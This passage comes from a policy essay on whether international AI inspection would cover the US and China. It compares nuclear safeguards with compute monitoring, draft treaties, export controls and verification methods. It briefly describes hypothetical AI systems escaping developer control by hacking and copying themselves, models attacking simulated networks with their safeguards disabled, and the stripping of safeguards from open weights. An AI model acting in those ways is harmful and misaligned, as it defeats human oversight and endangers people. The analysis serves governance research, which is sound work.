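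Reciprocity and a duty to reduce seem to have mattered more. Both were present in the missile treaties and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which produced by far the most inspection of the strongest states. A duty to reduce gives inspectors a commitment to check that the state could break. Reciprocity lets a state that accepts a visit demand one from its rival in return. The American surplus offer had neither, and the United States never put more than a small share of the material under inspection.

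The right to leave explains less, because every treaty in the table that took effect allowed withdrawal. But leaving the INF Treaty or New START also released the other side from its obligations, which gave each side a reason to stay. Withdrawing plutonium from inspection under the voluntary offer agreement releases no other state, so the main deterrent is embarrassment.

Five cases are not many, and the politics of the time may explain much of the pattern. All the arrangements except New START date from 1987 to 2000, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good and both had more weapons than they wanted. China is a useful check because it was never part of those bargains. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it accepts OPCW inspectors at its chemical plants on the same terms as Germany or Japan, but it still chooses which nuclear facilities to offer for inspection.

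## Do the reasons for exempting nuclear-weapon states apply to AI?

The reasons for exempting nuclear-weapon states apply only to an AI agreement meant to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to more countries. Under such an agreement, governments could inspect other countries and largely spare the leading developer states (currently the United States and China), whose companies or agencies build the most capable systems. If governments wanted to prevent a catastrophic accident or slow AI development, they would need to inspect those two first.

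### Who has the computing power

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips in large data centres, often for months. The computing power that trains and runs these models, called compute, is the nearest thing in AI to nuclear material, because the chips are expensive and inspectors could count them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that the chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Many of its steps have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59.

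Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The remaining 18% went to all other countries. The American share is rising and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the chips by number, but they are slower on average, partly because of American export controls.

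Individual sites differ just as much. Epoch AI, a research group, measures their capacity in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 81,000, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which is 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The Chinese figures are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its data on China's computing systems as lower bounds because much about the systems is hidden. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute, or as much as eight data centres the size of Horinger. American export rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries. Inspectors who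 visited only data centres inside China would miss the rented chips.

A country's share of compute is therefore only a rough guide to where danger might arise. Epoch AI also thinks the leading developers probably use less than half of all AI compute. But these chips can usually do other work, so a data centre that runs ordinary business software this month could help train a powerful model next month.

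### Who has the most capable models

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capability index was American. Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, with an average of seven. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November.

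Other reports make the two countries look almost level. Caixin Global (2026) gives a performance gap of 2.7%, from Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. These figures compare test scores, and a small difference in scores can represent months of work. In December 2025, for example, DeepSeek's best model scored about 5% below OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index, but it still hadn't quite matched a model OpenAI had released in April.

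All these comparisons cover only released models. A developer may spend months training a model, then test it and use it internally before announcing it. The real lead may therefore be longer than the measured one, and a dangerous capability could appear while the model is still secret. Belfield notes that until recently governments learned about new models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. An agreement that required inspection only at release would miss the period when a new capability first exists, usually at one of a few companies.

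### If the aim is to stop the spread

The argument for exempting nuclear-weapon states applies fairly well to AI if the aim is to keep capabilities from spreading to more countries. Like the NPT, an AI agreement could let the United States and China keep capabilities they already had while other countries promised not to acquire them. An American company's own model would not breach such an agreement, so inspectors could spend their time elsewhere.

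The leaders might also want such an agreement. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from limiting the number of nuclear states. The United States and China could come to share an interest in, for example, keeping powerful hacking tools away from criminals and smaller rivals.

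The comparison is weaker for theft. If plutonium is stolen, a stock check may show that some is missing. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. If a spy copies the files, the company still has the originals, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

The most valuable files to steal are in the leading states, so an agreement to prevent the spread of AI would need to check how well developers there protect them. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Companies at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not the best state hackers. So although an agreement could exempt the leading developers from limits on what they build, there would be less reason to exempt them from security checks.

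### If the aim is to prevent loss of control or mass harm

Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect whether a government has moved material into weapons. An AI disaster could happen without any hostile decision by a government. A company could train a system it believed was safe, and the system could then act against the company's wishes in ways nobody could stop. It might break into other computers or copy itself to places the company didn't control. A system could also do great damage by making a mistake in a job people had given it. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is.

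If the danger grows with capability, a leading developer will normally reach dangerous levels first. Suppose systems become hard to control at a certain level of capability, and an American company reaches that level in January. If the best Chinese company is seven months behind, it gets there in August, and developers in other countries get there later still. Inspectors who visited only other countries would be watching the wrong companies throughout the most dangerous period.

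Tests of hacking ability show the same order. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with American ones. In one test, the models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained the most serious kind of control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

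The test measured what models could do when told to attack a simulated network that no one was defending. It did not test whether they could escape control. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results don't show what ordinary customers can do, but they do suggest what a developer may have internally before it adds those safeguards.

The five nuclear-weapon states never promised not to make bombs. An agreement against loss of control of AI would have no equivalent group, because no government has an interest in building a system that nobody can control. The United States and China could therefore make the same promise as everyone else, and inspectors could check it in the same way.

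Other countries would also have a direct stake in those inspections, because an accident in one country could harm people anywhere. According to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University argues that the billions of people outside the United States and China deserve a say in how AI is governed. His argument is easier to ignore if the only worry is that those people's own governments will misuse AI.

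Competition could make an accident more likely. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. In that model, safety work can even increase the risk, because it encourages a developer to deploy an immature system sooner. The result is theoretical, but it gives some reason to check what developers do, even if they spend a lot on safety.

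### If the aim is to slow or cap development

An agreement to slow AI development would mainly bind the states that were developing it fastest. Suppose it banned any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. That is about twice Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. If each H100 equivalent does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the time a data centre needs to reach the cap is:

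seconds needed = 10²⁷ ÷ (H100 equivalents × 4 × 10¹⁴)

Colossus 2, with roughly 1.16 million equivalents, could reach the cap in 25 days. Horinger would need almost a year, and a university with 1,000 chips would need about 79 years. Inspectors would therefore have to watch Colossus 2 but could ignore almost every other computer in the world. Several data centres can share a training run, so inspectors would also have to watch groups of smaller sites under one owner.

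The number of developers they would have to deal with is less clear. Belfield thinks oversight could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading developers in the United States but a changing group of dozens in China. If Gul is right, inspectors in China would have more companies to monitor, each with less compute.

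A fixed cap would also become less useful as methods improved. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came out four months after Grok 4 and scored almost as well on Epoch AI's index. According to the same database, its training used less than a hundredth as much compute. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would give inspectors more sites to visit outside the two leading states. The largest sites would still be able to train the most capable models.

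### A hundred data centres

Suppose a leading state accepts inspection on the terms of a voluntary offer agreement and has 100 data centres large enough to train a dangerous model. (The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, according to Stanford HAI (2026), but most are much less powerful.) The government offers 20 of the 100 for inspection, and the inspectors select two. A company then begins a forbidden training run somewhere in the country.

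| Where the forbidden run takes place | Chance that inspectors visit the site |
|---|---|
| One of the 80 unlisted sites | 0 |
| A listed site chosen at random | 2 in 20, or 10% |
| Any of the 100 sites, chosen at random | 2 in 100, or 2% |
| A listed site that the company knows inspectors have not selected | 0 |

These are the chances that inspectors go to the right building. The chance that they find the breach is lower, because they might not recognise a forbidden run. And a company that wanted to cheat would not choose a site at random.

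Surprise visits would help only at the listed sites. If inspectors drew two new sites every month without warning, a six-month run at a listed site would have a 47% chance of a visit (1 − 0.9⁶). A run at an unlisted site would have no chance of a visit, however long it lasted.

If the government had to list all 100 sites, two surprise visits a month would give an 11% chance of reaching the right site within six months, and ten a month would give a 47% chance, wherever the run took place. A complete list is therefore more important than a larger number of inspections, because it leaves a company no site where it could cheat without risking a visit.

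Other governments could find some unlisted sites without inspectors. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's size partly from satellite images, including the cooling equipment visible in them. But satellite images do not show what the chips inside are computing. Under a voluntary offer, a government that spotted a suspicious building would have no right to send anyone inside.

### Harm from copied and released models

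Much of the harm from AI might happen far from the leading developers. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of the model's release, so that anyone could download and run it. During the British and American tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average.

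A developer can build safeguards into an open model, but users can remove them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that removing them takes a few dozen training examples and only minutes. Nobody could list every computer on which a criminal might then run the model. Gomes also warns that restricting access to models may push users towards places with even less oversight.

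Although this is a good reason not to rely on inspecting large data centres alone, it does little to justify sparing the leading states. Once a model's weights are public, there is little left to inspect, so the last chance to check the model is before its developer publishes them. The strongest open models of mid-2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both came from China, so inspectors would have had to check them in a leading developer state.

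### Could the leaders be more careful?

Some people would rather keep the current leaders ahead than slow them down with inspections. Anthropic, a leading American developer, argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments do not set the rules for AI or use the best models for repression. The company would benefit from such a policy, but its worry about repression is reasonable.

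A lead could also make an accident less likely. If an American company is seven months ahead, it can spend three months testing a new system and still release it first. If inspections delayed only that company, its rivals would catch up and it might feel it had to skip the tests. Delaying everyone equally would leave the gap about the same, so this is a stronger argument against inspecting only one leader than against inspecting both.

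A lead also doesn't guarantee that a company will use the extra time for testing, and it may not have much extra time. Hatz cites Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project that important ideas would leak even under wartime security, leaving little time for safety work. If other governments depend on the leader's caution, they have good reason to check it.

### Would powerful states refuse?

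The United States and China might refuse a cap on AI however good the arguments for it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a cap on AI in the same way, since it would have to stop while it was behind. The United States could object to giving up a lead that its companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars to gain.

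But each government also has a strong reason to want inspectors in the other's country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without much better information about who has the chips. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggled chips is more than five times its lowest. The Chinese government cannot easily tell what American companies have built but not released. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both governments have expressed concern about AI's risks.

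Neither side can expect to inspect the other without accepting inspectors itself, as Washington and Moscow did for their nuclear missiles. Each side could instead threaten to sabotage the other's most dangerous AI projects, an idea Hatz traces to Hendrycks and colleagues. But a government would need to know what its rival was building to make such a threat sensibly, so it would still want some way to find out.

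Secrecy is a harder problem. An inspector might learn how to copy a valuable model, and Hatz notes research by Ding showing that countries need considerable trust to share complex safety technology. Belfield describes a method that reveals less, in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the calculations. The method works only for chips the auditor knows about, so both countries would still have to agree on a complete list.

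The United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so it would probably have to open far more data centres to inspection. But American analysts know so little about China's chips that they might learn more from each visit than China would.

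## Would proposed AI agreements inspect the leading developer states?

Some proposed AI agreements would put foreign inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, but no government has adopted one. The proposals with the most extensive inspections are meant to cap or halt AI development. Others would review national regulators, or use access to chips to limit what other countries can build. No law passed so far requires the United States or China to open a data centre to an international inspector.

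The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has 15 articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had earlier combined principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention in a draft moratorium. Belfield proposes a pair of institutions modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. Trager, Harack and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), instead propose certifying countries according to how well they regulate AI.

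The table compares these designs with existing and pending rules, using the questions that matter most under a voluntary offer agreement.

| Arrangement | Who is bound | Who lists the sites | Who chooses what to inspect | National-security exclusion | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Every party, including the United States and China | Each party, which must list all but the smallest clusters of AI chips | Inspectors monitor every listed site; visits to suspect sites need American and Chinese approval | None, but lighter access at sensitive sites | Any party, with 12 months' notice and after giving up its AI chips |
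| "IAEA for AI" and "NPT for AI" | Members, probably the United States and its allies | Not settled, though a registry would track advanced chips | The agency, concentrating on the largest data centres | Not settled | Not settled, but outsiders could not import advanced chips |
| Jurisdictional certification | States that want a certificate for their civilian AI | National regulators | The agency, which reviews regulators rather than sites | All military AI | Any state, at a cost to its trade |
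| US and draft Chinese export controls | Exporters and, through them, foreign buyers | Nobody; the controls list goods and technologies | The exporting government | Domestic use is outside the controls | Either government can change its rules; buyers can only do without |
| EU AI Act | Companies that offer AI in the EU | Companies, which report their most powerful models | The European Commission | Systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes | Companies, by leaving the EU market |
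| Council of Europe convention | States that join | Nobody | Nobody | Activities that protect national security, and all national defence | Any party, on notice |

### A treaty that binds both leaders

The MIRI draft forbids every party from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval for runs above 10²². The ban's limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that used about three times as much.

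Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would report each cluster's location, number of chips and serial numbers, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. A government therefore could not choose which of its larger sites to offer. Scher and colleagues considered a voluntary system but rejected it because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

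They set the cut-off at 16 chips because a smaller cluster would take too long to break the ban. If each H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which is optimistic, then:

time to reach the ban = 10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

Better training methods would shrink that margin. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen roughly threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After four more years at that rate, a model of the same ability would need 1/81 as much, and the same 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This rule may be harder to enforce than the limits on chips, since a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

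Inspectors would monitor the registered sites continuously. If they could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The draft has no national-security exclusion. Military and intelligence data centres could have more automatic instruments and fewer foreign visitors, but their operators would still have to show that they were not training a banned model. An exclusion would be dangerous at this limit, because a military data centre with 50,000 H100s could exceed it in less than six hours.

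The United States and China would have the same duties as the other parties but far more power. They would be the first members of the Executive Council, and others would join only if both agreed. Either could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body, and together they could amend the treaty without asking any other party. A training run above 10²² calculations, in any country, would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either government could therefore block a Brazilian company's training run, a power Brazil would not have over American companies. No state has a veto on the IAEA's board, although the board reserves 13 of its 35 seats for technically advanced states, as Wasil and colleagues note.

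The two governments' control matters most for secret sites. The whole council would have to agree to a visit to a suspected site, so the United States or China could block any visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes to stop it. Once the MIRI treaty's council approved a visit, the country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

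If a government refused, others would normally start with sanctions or similar pressure. If there was credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows "protective actions" as a last resort, such as sabotage, seizing chips and air strikes on data centres. Few governments would bomb a data centre in the United States or China, so the threat would mostly affect weaker states. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but the IAEA lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after those strikes. Force might likewise destroy chips but leave everyone less sure of what remained.

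Leaving would also be much harder than under a voluntary offer agreement. A departing state would have to give a year's notice and, under supervision, disable its larger chip clusters or move them abroad to a place the council approved. The United States would have to give up most of the world's AI compute on terms acceptable to China. A government that had already decided to race for superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

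They also acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such a treaty. The United States would lose its lead in AI, and both countries would risk exposing secrets to inspectors.

### What the two countries could check

The United States and China could start with something smaller. Scher and colleagues describe one path, which they call hypothetical. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the location and capacity of the data centres. Each would also warn the other before a very large training run. They would test inspection methods only after these steps, and then negotiate a treaty with limits.

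The methods vary a good deal in how ready they are.

| Check | What it can do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use and sales records | Find large data centres | Probably works for sites above 10,000 H100s; uncertain at 1,000 and difficult below 100 |
| Visits, serial numbers, seals and cameras | Count chips and show whether anyone has moved them | Needs no new technology |
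| Meters for power, heat and network traffic | Show how hard the chips are working, with some clues about what they are doing | Instruments exist, but telling types of work apart is less reliable |
| Slow connections between chips | Let finished models run while making large-scale training impractical | Possible with the training methods of 2025; new methods could defeat it |
| Repeating a sample of the recorded work | Test whether the operator's records are true | Still needs development and trials |
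| Security features in the chips | Report on or restrict their use from a distance | Two to five years of development, plus time to replace or refit chips |

Rerunning recorded work is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear inspector's measurement. The operator logs what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work on chips they trust. If the results differ, the log is wrong. Suppose an operator has falsified 5% of the entries to hide a forbidden run. If inspectors rerun 60 entries, and a rerun always exposes a false one, they have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But this works only for chips the operator has declared, and inspectors would need to handle code and data that a company regards as its most valuable secrets.

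Security features in the chips could reduce the number of visits. A 2024 study by Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop features that a capable state could not defeat without a serious risk of being caught. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues saw little progress since that study and thought it would still take two to five years. They hoped that refitting existing chips would take another year or two. On those figures, reliable remote monitoring would arrive between late 2028 and late 2032. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or the chips would have to be switched off.

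Other specialists are also cautious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Some rely on chips or attached devices, and others on people, such as whistleblowers. Using several together could make up for the weaknesses of each, but the paper found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

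All these methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than at checking how people use an old one. This weakness matters more once finished models can help design their successors. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. A year later, the head of Anthropic treated it as a present problem and proposed that companies wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

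### Inspecting regulators instead of companies

The plan by Trager and colleagues would avoid most of these technical problems, because each country would remain responsible for inspecting its own companies and international staff would not need to enter data centres. An international AI organisation would set standards and certify countries whose laws and regulators met them. Members would refuse to import goods from an uncertified country if AI had gone into making them, and could also refuse to sell it chips.

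This approach has precedents that cover the strongest states. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise aviation. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, reviewed the United States in 2016 and faulted it for gaps in its rules on identifying companies' real owners. A similar AI body could publish a finding that the regulator in the United States or China was too weak.

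Such a review would be useful if the main danger were a careless company, since a good national regulator might catch the problem. It would do little against a government hiding its own project, because the regulator works for that government. The plan also covers only civilian AI, so a model trained in a military laboratory would be outside it, even if the same company had trained an almost identical model for the public.

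Belfield sees the difference between this approach and an IAEA for AI as a matter of degree. This approach would mainly judge countries, while the agency would monitor companies and data centres and might eventually inspect them itself.

### An agency without China

Belfield's proposed agency would begin by comparing safety tests and setting common standards, then check compliance remotely. It would inspect data centres last, and only the largest ones. Inspectors there might just open a few randomly chosen racks to see whether anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment.

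The paper does not exempt the United States. It assumes that the country would regulate its own developers, join the agency and accept its standards, and that members might in time let the agency's auditors into their data centres. But some of the American regulation that Belfield wanted to build on is no longer in force. In 2024, companies had to report their largest training runs under an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

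Belfield concludes that an agency of American allies without China is "more likely" because of general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to the chip controls, and American fears of espionage. Including China would stop either side from gaining by ignoring the rules, but Belfield doubts that this advantage is enough.

A second institution, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give the first its power, because its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. The supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the agreement could work with only those five. Belfield and others estimated that the chips involved made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips, and a registry could start with reports from six companies.

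On paper this differs from the NPT, because no country is permanently in the lower class. China could buy chips if it met the agency's standards and let others verify that it did, which would be an improvement on a complete ban. In practice, an agency made up of American allies would decide whether China had qualified. Those allies would also find it difficult to cut off the United States, which designs most of the chips and protects several of the countries that make them.

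The last part of Belfield's plan would widen the gap. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in a joint project, with the data centres in the United States and the US government making the main decisions. Private developers would gradually join because the project would get the best chips first. Adversaries, above all China, would stay outside, and the chip restrictions would keep them from competing at the cutting edge.

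The project might still be open to inspection. Belfield suggests that its members could show adversaries edited risk assessments, tell them when training runs are due, and perhaps even let them send inspectors. China could then inspect the leading project without having a project of its own. The paper mentions a separate arms control treaty for AI only as a subject for later work.

China would probably see little benefit in such an arrangement, because it would be accepting permanent second place in return for being able to observe the leader. Hatz describes similar plans as "clubs" of advanced countries and reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues warn such clubs could deepen global inequality. Critics make the same charge against the nuclear system. Belfield acknowledges that they may also make it against the Secure Chips Agreement, and that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab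 Emirates could resent limits on their chips.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would build more of the controls into the chips. An international body somewhat like the IAEA would oversee hardware that records large training runs and limits unrecorded ones. If every chip had this hardware, the rules would apply in the United States as well as in Brazil. But most of the companies that design the chips are American, so the US government would have to agree first.

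### Export controls

Existing controls apply to the countries that receive the technology. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, mainly to China. American officials can also visit foreign buyers to check that the chips are at their declared locations, but foreign officials have no matching right to check chips in the United States.

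In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration went further and published a rule that divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners would face few limits on chips. Most other countries would have quotas, with exceptions for companies that met American security standards, and China and a few others would stay largely cut off. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule, just before companies had to comply. The rule was probably the closest any government has come to an NPT for chips, though it was a US regulation that other countries had not agreed to.

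Smuggling is the main reason to track exported chips. Gomes describes a network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before the US Department of Justice broke it up in December 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported.

One way to do this is to time a reply. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question that only that chip can answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so:

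greatest possible distance = reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 km

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away, so a chip that should be in Frankfurt would fail the test if it were in Shanghai. The test cannot show what the chip is computing, and a slow reply might only mean a poor connection. Because the bill is about exported chips, it also would not help China find chips in the United States.

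On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers, but not to let the customer use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would have simpler licensing. ChinaTalk reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

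The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. The draft might help a little, but it regulates only what leaves China. Under either the draft or the American controls, a company could train and use a dangerous model at home without exporting anything.

### Security exclusions in European law

The EU AI Act comes closer to foreign inspection of a leading developer. It applies to any company that offers AI in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, as Gomes explains. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can demand documents, test the model itself and fine the company.

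European officials can therefore examine an American model without asking the US government. But their power depends on the company wanting European customers. The Act also does not cover research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so it is less useful during the months when only a company's own staff use a powerful new model.

The Act does not cover systems intended only for military, defence or national-security purposes. This exclusion is somewhat narrower than the one in the American nuclear agreement, which covers whole facilities "associated with" national-security activities. A model that only an army uses is exempt, however powerful it is, but if the company also sells that model to the public, the Act applies to the public version.

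The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the United States is among the countries that have signed it. The convention has a broader exclusion. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. Governments can either apply the convention's duties to private companies or take other measures to deal with them. They report to each other on what they have done, and the convention creates no international inspectors.

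A military data centre in a leading state would therefore fall outside both European laws, jurisdictional certification and the export controls. Of the arrangements in the table, only the MIRI draft clearly requires a government to declare such a centre.

### Oversight at home

The heads of leading American AI companies now say that they want more outside oversight. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably.

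In November, Amodei (2026) followed with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the risks and let outsiders test the models. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block a training run it considered too risky. After building a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. Amodei opposes a general pause.

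According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped the rules to serve itself. Sacks has a point, because large companies can absorb the cost of evaluators more easily than small ones. But the plan targets a handful of developers that already spend billions of dollars, and it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs.

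Karpf (2026), who wants stronger regulation, raises a similar suspicion in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. The suspicion would be easier to answer if the evaluators did not depend on the company for pay or access, and could report to the government without the company's permission.

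Even a strict version of the plan would be domestic oversight, which differs from international inspection. For example, the NRC keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant in the United States, as Scher and colleagues mention, but the IAEA had none of those plants under full safeguards in 2023. Under the plan, an evaluator at Anthropic might discover that a new model could escape human control, and might then persuade the US government to stop its training. China would learn of this only if the US government told it, and could not check a report that everything was fine.

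Domestic evaluators could still make a later agreement easier. They would know the data centres, keep records that a foreign inspector could check, and learn to protect secrets while working inside a company. But the American and Chinese governments would have to decide separately to let each other's inspectors in, and they have made only modest commitments so far. Both acknowledged the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain in 2023. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not provide for inspections.

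The United States has openly opposed anything like an IAEA for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that July, but emphasised cooperation and access for developing countries rather than inspection.

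The United Nations has created a scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI, but neither can inspect anyone. It has moved a little further on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
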